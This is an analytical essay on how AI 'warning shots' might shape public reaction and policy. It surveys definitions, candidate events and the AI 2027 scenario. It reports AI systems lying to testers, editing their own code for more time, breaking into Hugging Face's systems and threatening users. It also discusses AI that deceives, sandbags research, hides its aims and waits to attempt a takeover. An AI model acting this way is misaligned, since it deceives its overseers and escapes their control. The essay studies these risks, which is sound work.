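# Warning shots, public reaction and backlash in AI scenarios

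## What a warning shot is and how one could change an AI scenario

In writing about advanced AI, a warning shot is an AI event, short of irreversible catastrophe, that leads people to take a larger AI danger seriously. The plot of many stories about the future of AI depends on one. An AI system does something alarming, such as breaking out of a laboratory's computers or cutting off a city's power. People then recognize the danger, and governments pass limits on AI that they would not have considered a month earlier. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the EA Forum (the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk), argues for taking this plot seriously because pauses in development or mandatory oversight may look politically hopeless until a concrete incident makes the fear behind them respectable.

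The warning-shot plot depends on two large assumptions. The first is that something goes visibly wrong while there is still time to act. The second is that publics, courts and governments respond by restraining AI, when they might just as well do nothing or seek more of it.

### Scenarios, forecasts and branch points

A scenario is a story about a possible future in which each event leads to the next. The method goes back to Herman Kahn and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, in the 1950s. Kahn wrote out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and used them to convince the US Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently, some of them tolerably. In *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, Millett (2014) likens these early scenarios to the synopsis of a film or play.

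A forecast estimates what will happen, usually by extending past trends. The UK's Government Office for Science, which publishes a guide to scenario methods for civil servants, considers this insufficient for decisions whose effects last decades, because trend-based forecasting assumes that the world will stay broadly the same. A scenario writer can drop that assumption and doesn't have to say how likely the story is. Practitioners have long disagreed about whether scenarios should include probabilities. The dispute matters for warning shots because readers can easily mistake a vivid account of a public alarmed by AI for a prediction.

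Scenario writers decide which stories to tell by looking for critical uncertainties. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, the British government used the term in a 2026 set of AI scenarios for factors that are both highly important and highly uncertain, and gave each factor an axis running between two extremes. A branch point is the moment in a story when one such uncertainty is resolved. Suppose a model copies itself onto rented servers in March and an engineer finds the copy in April. From there, the same story could continue with the engineer keeping quiet and the companies racing each other as before, or with the engineer calling a newspaper and parliament holding hearings.

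### Competing definitions

People use the term "warning shot" to mean different things. *What is a "warning shot"?*, an explainer from the reference site AISafety.info, traces its use in AI safety to a 2019 essay by the researcher Paul Christiano. The explainer defines a warning shot as an AI-caused event that greatly increases concern about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Its example is a human-level AI that tries to take over a data centre and fails before doing much harm.

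The EA Forum wiki entry *Warning shot* sets a far higher bar for harm. It defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. It uses "warning sign" for any event that raises concern, whether or not anyone gets hurt, such as the publication of a very persuasive book. EA Forum editors note that people sometimes use "warning shot" to mean "warning sign".

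Other definitions set a threshold for the reaction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, asked for plausible warning shots in a 2020 discussion on the forum LessWrong. He counted only events that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people (including governments and AI researchers) who were then sceptical or dismissive of existential risk from AI. Another participant thought this too demanding, because COVID-19 would probably fail the same test as a warning shot for worse pandemics. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, also on LessWrong, calls a warning shot convincing if more than half of policy-makers want to stop AI development afterwards. This test differs from Kokotajlo's because a policy-maker can come to believe in the danger and still oppose a halt.

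After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face in July 2026, people also discussed "clean" warning shots, in which AI is unambiguously at the centre of the event. The term describes only the event, regardless of how anyone responded.

| Definition | Must harm occur? | Must people react? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any event that raises concern ("warning sign") | No | Yes, at least a little |
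| A global catastrophe that raises concern | Yes | Yes, enough to reduce existential risk |
| An AI-caused event that greatly raises concern | No | Yes, strongly |
| An event that changes the minds of more than half of the relevant sceptics | No | Yes, past a fixed threshold |
| An event after which more than half of policy-makers want to stop AI development | No | Yes, and in one particular direction |
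| An event with AI unambiguously at the centre ("clean") | No | No |

A foiled break-out that the public ignores would count as a warning shot only under the last row. The choice of definition also determines what a scenario writer can claim. If the definition includes the public's reaction, "a warning shot will make people care" is true by definition, and the only uncertainty is whether one will ever occur. Otherwise, warning shots can be common without making people care.

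### Fire alarms, near misses and disasters

In this literature, a fire alarm is narrower than a warning shot. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, took the idea from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In follow-up versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back because they fear looking foolish, and each person mistakes the others' apparent calm for real calm.

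An alarm bell removes that fear because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out. It does this even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that no event will work as such an alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual ability. He argued that there will be evidence, but that it is "always going to be arguable".

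The milestones so far support this. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, also from AISafety.info, gives the example of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which could have served as an alarm if people had agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025, but no such agreement existed. Earlier milestones in chess, Go and the Turing test had also passed without one.

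So a fire alarm, unlike a warning shot, doesn't have to reveal any danger and can be a harmless achievement. An event can also frighten many people and still fail as an alarm. If each of a hundred legislators is privately frightened but believes the other ninety-nine aren't, none of them wants to act first.

"Near miss" and "disaster" are simpler terms because they describe only the event, so an observer can apply them without measuring public reaction. A near miss is a chain of events that could have ended in serious harm but didn't, through luck or because someone stepped in. In a disaster, the harm happens. Under most of the definitions above, either could be a warning shot.

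### Gwern's objection, tested on Sydney

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, Gwern Branwen, an essayist on AI, denies that near misses will serve as warning shots and thinks the whole concept is confused. Gwern was reacting to Sydney, the chatbot persona that appeared in Microsoft's search engine Bing in early 2023 and made threats against users, including to kill them or report them to the police.

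Gwern writes that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing bad happens in a warning shot; if something did, people would call it a shot or a disaster. When soldiers at a checkpoint fire to warn a car and end up killing the passengers, newspapers don't describe the deaths as caused by a warning shot. Because nothing bad happened, another observer can dismiss the same event as a trivial bug. So a sceptic who promises to worry about AI once there has been a warning shot hasn't said what evidence would convince them.

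Gwern also argues that early failures will look amateurish and even adorable, as a small child's death threats do, and that people will then treat the absence of consequences as evidence of safety. Gwern compares this with the Cold War, whose near-launches some people now cite as proof that it was never going to end in nuclear war. Investigators of industrial accidents regularly find the same pattern, which they call the normalisation of deviance. Warnings came, nothing bad followed at once, and everyone had reasons to carry on.

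Sydney fits the psychological claim well. Its threats were lurid and plainly came from an AI. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for Bing, treated them as a bug to patch. Users set Sydney's outbursts to music and made memes of them, and in August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY". Gwern holds that the patches fixed nothing fundamental. Sydney-like personas turned up in later models, though by then hardly anyone found this alarming. The most striking case was the untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training data had probably included the published transcripts.

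But Sydney had no means of carrying out its threats, and its users knew it. The episode shows that people laugh off an AI that menaces them without power. It is weak evidence about an AI that does damage, and Gwern keeps damaging events out of the discussion by stipulating that nothing bad happens in a warning shot. Plenty of people use the term otherwise. One reader of Gwern's remarks had always taken it to mean a disaster on the scale of a successful terrorist attack, with the warning being of something worse to come. (The same reader doubted that this would suffice. If a hacker group's rogue AI caused a trillion dollars of damage, people might draw a lesson about terrorism or cybersecurity and none about AI.)

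In the 1990s, political scientists studying disasters worked out a better answer to the charge of circularity. A focusing event, a term John Kingdon coined in 1984, is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland made the concept measurable by defining a "potential focusing event" as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals possible future harm, affects a definable place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. In *After Disaster*, he applied the concept to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The definition does not include what people do next. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster* that the term includes the word "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will get.

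The AI counterpart is a candidate event, which is an event that might serve as a warning shot, named before anyone knows how people will react. One example is "An AI system copies itself out of its developer's servers and runs on hardware that the developer does not control." Whether that has happened doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 analysis that argues for an immediate halt to frontier development, lists about twenty candidates, from a stock market crash to AI systems that refuse to fight. Defining the event separately from the reaction removes the circularity. The remaining part of Gwern's objection is a prediction that most people will shrug off such events, which can be tested against evidence.

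### Six links from event to lasting policy

For a warning shot to lead to lasting restraint on AI, six things must happen in order: an event occurs, people notice it, they attribute it to AI, they react in favor of restraint, binding policy follows, and that policy lasts. The overall probability can be low even if each step is likely. If each step had an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the probability of all six would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

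A warning shot may never come, or may come too late. In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo argued that only a narrow band of ability lies between an AI too stupid to do frightening damage and one too clever to fail at a takeover, and that systems inside the band would mostly bide their time. He gave about a 5% chance that an AI would attempt a takeover and fail. A participant who thought Kokotajlo's bar was too high expected far more trouble, such as AI employees embezzling funds and AI soldiers deserting, though developers might fix those failures and leave only the patient, treacherous ones. A loss of control may also have no single identifiable moment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes it as something that would probably not happen overnight. A researcher quoted in *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* would change their mind on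 seeing an AI take control of a data centre, but according to the post, it would probably be too late by then.

How strongly an event holds the attention of the public or decision-makers (its salience) depends less on its technical gravity than on how much it disrupts daily life. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* compares two cyberattacks, neither of which involved AI agents. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. The attack was sophisticated but made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021 criminals got into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company suspended operations, drivers queued for petrol and the White House intervened. Gradual change is even harder to notice. The US military's Maven system, which uses AI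 to find targets, has grown since 2017 to an estimated 80,000 users without any single moment of public alarm.

People also have to attribute the event to AI rather than to a person, a company or bad luck. People would not blame AI for a pandemic even if it had helped to design the pathogen. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and in an AI-assisted pandemic the decisive evidence might be in chat records that an AI company had deleted or preferred to hide. In a thought experiment that circulates among AI safety activists, an AI kills thousands of intensive-care patients through the machines it runs. One hospital reports a power failure and another a faulty software update, lawyers protect their clients, and by the time investigators find the cause, the public has moved on. But an event that people wrongly blame on AI could be as effective a warning shot as one that AI caused.

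**Direction of reaction.** A shock can lead to restraint of the technology, faster development of it, or defences that don't affect its development. Restraint usually requires backlash, meaning hostility towards the technology or its makers strong enough to produce demands for limits. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its model Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign. It then argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also made it crucial for defence. Military shocks favour faster development even more strongly. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with cutting casualties by up to 30%, and a public that hears this will want robots for its own army.

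Public anger can lead to binding policy only if there is a proposal to pass. Kingdon calls the opportunity a policy window, a short period in which a proposal that was politically impossible can become law. In his account, problems, proposed solutions and politics run as three separate streams, and the window opens when they meet. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that most windows close unused, and that the solution may have to exist before attention arrives because attention tends to move on before anyone can design one. Strong attention can even produce deadlock. School shootings repeatedly dominate the American agenda but seldom change policy, which DeLeo and colleagues attribute to rival camps filling the debate with their own versions of the problem. They also warn that a new law is not always a change of course, since many only send more money to existing programmes.

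**Durability.** The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an issue-attention cycle. A dramatic event alarms people and makes them briefly confident that the problem can be solved. They then learn what they would have to give up to solve it, get discouraged or bored, and turn to another issue. Downs wrote that institutions founded at the peak of attention "almost always persist", and he pointed to the Office of Economic Opportunity, created for the American War on Poverty. The office did not survive the 1970s, but some of its programmes did, including Head Start. Birkland's work gives more weight to lasting effects. For example, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and produced the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. A reasonable test of durable policy change is whether a binding rule or institution is still in force, and still enforced,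 at least five years after the shock. For AI that test is demanding and perhaps slightly wrong, since a rule that lapsed after two years could still have covered the two years that decided how the scenario turned out.

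## Candidate first events and how strongly each would register

Candidate events fall into roughly eight types. Two would start inside an AI company: a worrying laboratory finding or demonstration, and a leak by an insider. Two others involve harm that nobody intended. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) may act outside its limits against a third party, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, or automated systems may fail together and crash a market. People may also deliberately use AI to attack an essential service such as power or fuel, to start a pandemic, or to run autonomous weapons in war or policing. Finally, AI may cause sudden job losses simply by working as its buyers hoped, without a malfunction or an attacker.

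### Eight criteria for comparing them

The 2026 LessWrong analysis that lists about twenty candidates also proposes a way to grade them. It counts a warning shot as successful if it leads to effective action against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and it sets eight criteria:

- Likely: the event is plausible given what people now know about AI.
- Timely: it happens early enough for people to respond before prevention becomes impossible.
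- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
- Sudden: the shock arrives over a short period, so that society experiences a single moment and doesn't gradually get used to a new normal.
- Unexpected: it lies well outside what observers thought plausible. People learn nothing from an event they had fully predicted, and they write off a mildly surprising one as bad luck.
- Attributed to AI: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
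- Backlash: it makes people hostile to further AI development, and doesn't make them want more AI or better protection against its effects.
- Response available: a worked-out policy exists and has well-placed advocates, and people have already tried the easier policies and seen them fail.

The analysis grades each event as pass, uncertain or fail on the first seven criteria. It omits the eighth because that criterion depends on what advocates have prepared and hardly at all on the event.

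Some of these criteria conflict. The more plausible an event looks beforehand, the less it surprises people when it happens. An AI that does more harm is also probably more capable, so the most visceral events would tend to come late. A commenter on LessWrong argued that an AI accident as frightening as Chernobyl would probably mean that systems nobody could control were very close.

The criteria also reflect the aim of halting frontier development. A cyberattack that led every water company to rebuild its defences would fail the backlash criterion, though many scenario writers would consider that result important.

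### Cyberattacks on essential services

In 2015, attackers compromised the information systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. In 2016, attackers briefly took a substation outside Kyiv offline, but they had meant to do longer-lasting damage.

The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline used a much cruder method, holding the company's billing systems to ransom, and the company paid $4.4 million. But the fuel shortage that followed raised prices and set off panic buying. The analysis calls this arguably the most widely felt cyber event in American history.

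According to the analysis, the next attack of this kind will almost certainly involve AI, because the relevant abilities have already spread. Attackers have used AI agents to breach nine Mexican government agencies and in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. A cyberattack also disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, but investigators had not confirmed that AI was involved when the analysis appeared.

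Attribution is easier for cyberattacks by AI agents than for most deliberate misuse, because agents leave a trace by changing code faster than people can type, and the company whose model the attackers used may catch them itself. But these attacks are less likely to cause surprise or backlash. Cyberattacks are familiar from history and films, and experts have warned about them for years, so a gradual increase might never produce a shared moment of alarm. When people do become alarmed, they tend to favour buying AI for defence. If a hostile state carried out the attack during a wider crisis, most of the anger would be directed at that state. But if disruption continued long enough, the public might conclude that AI-aided defence could not keep up with AI-aided attack, and turn against both.

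### A pandemic that someone started with AI's help

People often think of a pandemic first, and it is the best example of how an event can draw enormous public attention and still fail as a warning about AI. According to the analysis, a pandemic is likely enough to worry about. Current models have increased the number of people who could work on dangerous pathogens. Developers try to block this use but don't always succeed, and nobody can reliably safeguard an open model, because people can download and alter it.

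Such a pandemic would easily be visceral, sudden and unexpected. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and an engineered pathogen could be worse. But governments struggling with overflowing hospitals would have little capacity for AI policy, while data centres could keep running much as before. People could lose their last good chance to regulate AI while dealing with the harm it had helped cause.

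Attributing an outbreak to AI requires finding out where the pathogen came from and whether AI made a real difference to the person who built it. The origin is often hard to determine. A century later, researchers still don't know where the 1918 influenza began. AI's contribution is even harder to determine, because epidemiologists have no established way to identify it, and a pathogen designed with AI's help may look no different from one designed without it, or from a natural one.

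That leaves the conversations with the model. A trained biologist could spread a hundred harmless-looking questions over six accounts and three companies' models, then do the sensitive part with an open model on a computer at home. None of the companies would have a conversation that looks dangerous. They might also have deleted any conversations their filters didn't flag, and filters that failed to stop the biologist probably didn't flag any.

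Even a confession might not produce backlash. Many people associate AI in biology with new medicines, and AI would probably help develop the vaccine. Obvious precautions, such as using AI to screen orders for synthetic DNA, would require more AI. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes how AI companies might respond. They could blame the terrorist and ask for freedom to build a better pandemic-defence AI. If the terrorist had used a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards), the companies could argue that the model was too stupid to resist it and that a smarter model would fix the problem.

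This argument is strong, but it may underrate how readily people blame without proof. The criterion concerns what the public believes, and a public that already distrusted AI companies might blame AI because of a single leaked chat. By contrast, attribution would be easy for a foiled plot, with a suspect in court and chat records among the exhibits, but nobody would have fallen ill.

### Military and police uses

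The military cases fail as warning shots mainly because they would provoke little backlash. Officers who start out sceptical reportedly come round with use, and according to the analysis, American leaders would want a larger lead rather than a limit if a rival caught up. Command systems are also hard for the public to see. Adding language models to Maven, the American targeting system, made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, but much of what such systems do is classified.

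Armed robots are far more visible, and decades of films have prepared audiences to react to them. Yet successive milestones in their use have passed without a major global reaction. Ukraine's defence ministry reported nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first quarter of 2026. Russian soldiers have surrendered to machines, and in April 2026 Ukraine captured a position using only unmanned platforms. The press covers these events as defence-industry news. Drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused regional outrage but no lasting response.

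According to the analysis, if the public does become alarmed about AI, it will be when people see robots suppressing a crowd of their fellow citizens. Even then, they might blame the police department or the robots' manufacturer and never think of the companies developing advanced AI.

A subtler candidate would be AI-written control software that let one ordinary drone beat ten others or reach a heavily guarded target. That might alarm generals who had paid little attention to AI, but most of them would want the software. Only governments that had fallen behind, and had good enough intelligence to know it, would have a reason to favour restraint.

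Surveys give some reason to doubt that the public would follow the generals. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment on AI in warfare, policing and the workplace, run in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents judged hypothetical policies whose features varied at random. They strongly supported regulation, generally put safety ahead of innovation, and tended to prefer international collaboration to national authority. But they answered in December 2025, without a fresh shock in mind, and may feel differently about international rules after watching an enemy's robots win a battle.

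### The types without grades

The analysis also lists demonstrations, escaped AI systems, a stock market crash, job losses and whistleblowing as candidates, but doesn't grade them. The judgements below on these five apply its criteria but aren't taken from any source.

**Laboratory findings.** These are the most timely candidates, and many already exist. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have lied to the researchers testing them, and a system from Sakana AI tried to edit its own code to get more time for a task. Attribution is nearly perfect, though a sceptic can say that researchers contrived the test. Such findings score low on viscerality because nobody gets hurt and most people never hear of them.

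An untrue story drew much more attention. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, told a small audience about a simulated drone that turned on its operator. According to Spyscape's *WarGPT*, headlines about military AI killing its operator spread around the world before the Air Force denied the story, and they often played down the fact that it was supposed to be a simulation. Unlike most real findings, the anecdote had a victim and a plot familiar from films.

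A contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that researchers build different demonstrations of AI danger for politicians, military leaders and the public, and get each audience to agree beforehand that a successful demonstration would require action. This would make it harder for people to decide afterwards, as they often do, that the demonstration proved nothing.

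Laboratory evidence can also influence politicians by persuading experts. In one well-known example, an AI that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly, collecting points without finishing the race. The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan found the lesson blindingly obvious, but later conceded that the video had been useful for explaining the problem. If politicians mostly follow expert consensus, a finding that persuades a few hundred researchers could matter more than the public attention it receives would suggest.

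**An AI acting outside its limits.** The break-in at Hugging Face showed that this can happen before AI is powerful enough to take over. Attribution should be strong because the developer has logs and there is no human attacker to blame, although the public may still treat the event as a company's negligence. Restraint is a more natural response here than after a deliberate attack because the fault lies in the technology. Salience depends almost entirely on the victim. An intrusion into a site that programmers use is abstract to most people, while the same intrusion into a hospital's booking system would affect thousands of them within hours.

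**Market crashes and other automated failures.** In 2020, the news site Mind Matters listed market crashes caused by trading software among AI's failures, and predicted that such failures would become more frequent and more serious. *AI Accidents*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that AI could cause more accidents than the technologies behind famous disasters, such as the space shuttle and nuclear power. It also warns that the machine-learning models of 2020 could still be in use decades later, just as airlines, stock exchanges and federal agencies still rely on COBOL, a programming language from 1960.

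A financial crash would be hard to attribute to AI. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by as much as 9% and regained most of the loss by the close. American regulators traced the crash to one large automated sale that high-speed trading programs had amplified. Five years later, prosecutors also blamed a trader in London who had placed fake orders. Financial crashes nearly always have several plausible explanations, and the remedy, usually a rule for markets, depends on which one is accepted. People in the LessWrong discussions disagree about whether a crash would make the public pay attention. One expected that an AI-driven bank run would do so once it damaged a national economy. Another thought that AI would have to kill several people, and that deaths in self-driving cars wouldn't count.

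**Job losses.** People feel the loss of a job viscerally, and they can vote. But redundancies are spread over months, and employers, economists and unions can argue about how many were caused by AI, interest rates or earlier over-hiring. Backlash is likely, but its target is less certain. A coalition of workers, artists and people worried about extinction might agree on opposing the use of AI without sharing a view on its development. Rules against replacing call-centre staff would slow an AI company's revenue growth but wouldn't prevent it from training a more dangerous model.

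**A leak** of an insider's documents can reach the public early, and the source makes the connection to AI clear. The documents alone will rarely provoke a visceral reaction, and people may take them as evidence of one company's dishonesty. A leak probably matters most for how people react to other events. For example, a laboratory finding attracts far more interest once the public learns that a company hid it.

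The table gives each type of event a single estimate of salience, based on how visceral, sudden and unexpected it is. It summarizes the reasoning above for the three types the analysis covers.

| First event | Expected salience | Attribution to AI | Likely direction of reaction | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory finding or demonstration | Low for the public, moderate for experts | Strong, but open to the charge of a contrived test | Little reaction, or more testing | Own judgement |
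| AI acts outside its limits against a third party | Moderate; high if it stops a public service | Strong | Restraint | Own judgement |
| AI-aided cyberattack on an essential service | High if daily life stops, otherwise low | Fairly strong | Defences | LessWrong analysis |
| AI-aided pandemic | Very high | Weak | Defences and more AI in biology | LessWrong analysis |
| Military or police use of autonomous weapons | High for footage of police robots, low for command systems | Mixed; blame may fall on police or manufacturers | Faster development; restraint possible after police use | LessWrong analysis |
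| Market crash or other automated failure | High if people lose savings | Weak to moderate | Rules for the affected sector | Own judgement |
| Sudden job losses | High, but builds slowly | Moderate and disputed | Restraint of use more than of development | Own judgement |
| Leak by an insider | Low to moderate, depending on the documents | Strong, with blame on the company | Oversight of companies | Own judgement |

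The first event most likely to lead to lasting restraint is therefore an AI stopping something people use every day without anyone telling it to. The essay *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* (2026) argues that political groups now get their news from such different sources that they no longer share a reality. If that is right, any single event would be less likely to register with everyone, and all the estimates of salience may be too high.

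### Whether a useful warning would come at all

An AI with hostile aims would have good reason to behave well until it could win. Evan Hubinger, who works on getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, argued in 2020 that such AIs could all turn on people at once, with no earlier, smaller betrayal to serve as a warning. Hubinger expected the advanced AIs in use at any one time to be very similar. Training a model costs far more than running it, so most organizations would use copies of the same one, and competitors would imitate whatever had worked. If the first advanced model was deceptive and its developers missed this during training, nearly every deployed AI would be deceptive in much the same way, and they could coordinate.

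Kokotajlo added that this doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. The three skills that matter are taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would succeed. If all three improve gradually but the last two mature before the first, the AI's first serious attempt will succeed, because it won't make one until it expects to win. Mutinous sailors similarly keep their plans from the captain until enough of the crew has joined.

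Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that by the same reasoning, no human would ever deceive another until able to rule the world. Yet people embezzle and lie all the time, and sometimes get away with it. Shah described several ways deceptive AIs could give themselves away. One might be incompetent and get caught. Another might know that its developer was about to replace it and try a plan with little chance of success. Hubinger answered that in the second case, the replacement would probably have the same goals, so the AI could wait.

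Shah also gave probabilities, assuming that progress is gradual and that developers haven't solved the problem by the time AI systems can do the damage in question. Shah put 95% on minor deceptions, such as a cleaning robot that sweeps dust under the rug knowing that its owner would object, and 90% on acts comparable to crimes, such as an AI embezzling from the company it runs. Shah put 60% on major damage, such as blowing up a building, and 20% on a failed attempt to take over the world.

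Hubinger and Shah disagreed less than they seemed to. Hubinger was talking about deployed systems that do obvious harm while hiding their aims, whereas Shah also counted evidence from the laboratory. Both thought a failed takeover was unlikely. Researchers have since found deception in tests, which supports Shah on the smaller events. These findings are weak evidence about systems that wait before acting, since the deceptive AIs people discover are the ones that hid badly.

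Newer arguments suggest that a clumsy takeover attempt is somewhat more likely than it seemed in 2020. The EA Forum post on preparing for warning shots points out that developers now replace models often. A model that expected its successor to have different values would have a reason to risk an early attempt. AI abilities are also uneven, so a model could be excellent at hacking but poor at estimating its chances of success. A participant in Kokotajlo's discussion imagined an extreme case in which an AI that doesn't understand that it runs on a physical machine attempts a takeover and destroys the data centre it depends on.

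*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence wouldn't bungle an attack and leave people a chance to recover, so any disaster that people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker AI. The public could then reasonably conclude that the danger is weak, badly made AI. Engineers could also fail to learn what they need from such a disaster. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA identified probable causes down to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line. But when an AI model misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, usually without finding out what went wrong inside.

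This is a good reason to expect narrow responses, but it isn't especially hard for people who see a weak AI escape to imagine a stronger one doing the same. Whether they make that connection will depend a lot on who explains the event to them in the first week.

**The Lemoine effect.** Repeated early warnings may dull alarm before anything serious happens. *The Lemoine Effect*, an essay from If Anyone Builds It, names this after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed in 2022 for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. According to the essay, the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI too early. Others dismiss it, correctly given the technology of the day, and after that nobody can easily raise it again, even when the technology has caught up.

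Science fiction had long treated a machine's claim to have feelings as a red line. But models trained to imitate people made that claim while there was still little reason to believe them, and AI companies responded by training or instructing them not to. The essay predicts that people will get used to deception and escape attempts too. The first examples have been small and incoherent, and researchers are already used to them.

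Early false alarms use up the public's attention in some cases, but the claim that they always do is too strong. If it were true, concern should have fallen as the incidents accumulated. At least one long-standing advocate of AI safety instead reports that the number of people worrying has grown over fifteen years, and very fast since the start of 2026. The events on the essay's list also did hardly any harm. People may get used to an AI that tries to escape in a test and still react when one empties their bank account.

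**Many smaller failures.** Christiano expects a run of visible trouble rather than a single decisive shock, with periodic high-profile failures that would convince most people there is a serious problem. In a 2020 exchange with Christiano, Kokotajlo conceded that a series of minor events that gradually persuaded most sceptics would be just as good as one large event, and much more likely.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano argues that capable systems wouldn't all hide their abilities, because developers train AI to do impressive things and training weeds out any system that holds back. Before an AI could overpower humanity with some new technology, slightly weaker systems would already have transformed research or caused more ordinary disasters. But Christiano concedes that there may be no fire alarm, and that the time between AI's first large effects on the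 world and the world's complete transformation is more likely to be years than decades, and could be months. In 2019, Christiano gave humanity even odds of rising to such a challenge, but became less confident after COVID-19.

Gradual progress also has a drawback, because researchers may take each small step without careful evaluation. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* contrasts this with the first atomic test, before which physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Those physicists had a single, clear threshold at which to stop and check. Expecting warning shots can make the problem worse, because people may treat the absence of warnings as evidence of safety and become less cautious. A participant in one LessWrong discussion imagined a company defending the release of a new model on the grounds that no warning shots had occurred,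 so the model was very unlikely to be dangerous.

Other people think politicians don't need a disaster to take AI risk seriously. They argue that governments grasped the importance of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, and that AI threatens politicians' lives as well as everyone else's. On this view, most people haven't paid attention yet, and a public statement or a harmless incident could change that. One objection is that people form many of their beliefs emotionally, and abstract danger seldom moves them. Vivid fiction might, and that was the aim of *Slaughterbots*, a short film about tiny killer drones.

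*If Anyone Builds It* also offers a precedent for a shock that leads to a response with little logical connection to it. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse. A minor disaster involving a simple AI could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, if officials in several governments had one ready. Officials with a plan to build AI faster could use such a disaster just as easily.

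## The leak in AI 2027 and the political turn in AI 2040: Plan A

The two best-known scenarios for how advanced AI might arrive, *AI 2027* (April 2025) and *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), both come from the AI Futures Project, an American research non-profit that Kokotajlo directs. In both, the public becomes alarmed shortly before somebody has to choose between slowing down and racing on. A leaked memo causes the alarm in *AI 2027*. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, it builds over several years and peaks in a presidential election.

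### The leaked memo

Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean as a forecast of what might happen if nothing much changed. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. By autumn 2027, its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

Public opinion is negative long before the leak. In the first half of AI 2027, which Manuel reposted on the EA Forum, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026. By July 2027, only 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. Most of this hostility is about jobs.

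In September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks far more than honesty, and it has ended up with its own aims, which it plans to pass on to its successor. OpenBrain gets only indirect signs of this. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some tasks in alignment research (getting AI to pursue what its makers intend) when random noise is added to them, though noise should make them worse. The most likely explanation is that Agent-4 has been deliberately doing this research badly. Monitoring of its internal activity also picks up thoughts about deception and takeover that its tasks give it no reason to have.

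The safety team writes a memo and asks to suspend Agent-4. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a pause could give China the lead.

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, which runs the story under the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". The public has not heard of Agent-4 before. The article also cites tests of Agent-4's ability to help make biological weapons, persuade people and automate most white-collar jobs.

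The event in AI 2027 is a leaked laboratory finding, and nobody has been hurt. Neither laboratory findings nor leaks would normally attract much public attention, so AI 2027 adds other grievances to explain the strong reaction. AI already does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots have been trying to influence American opinion for years.

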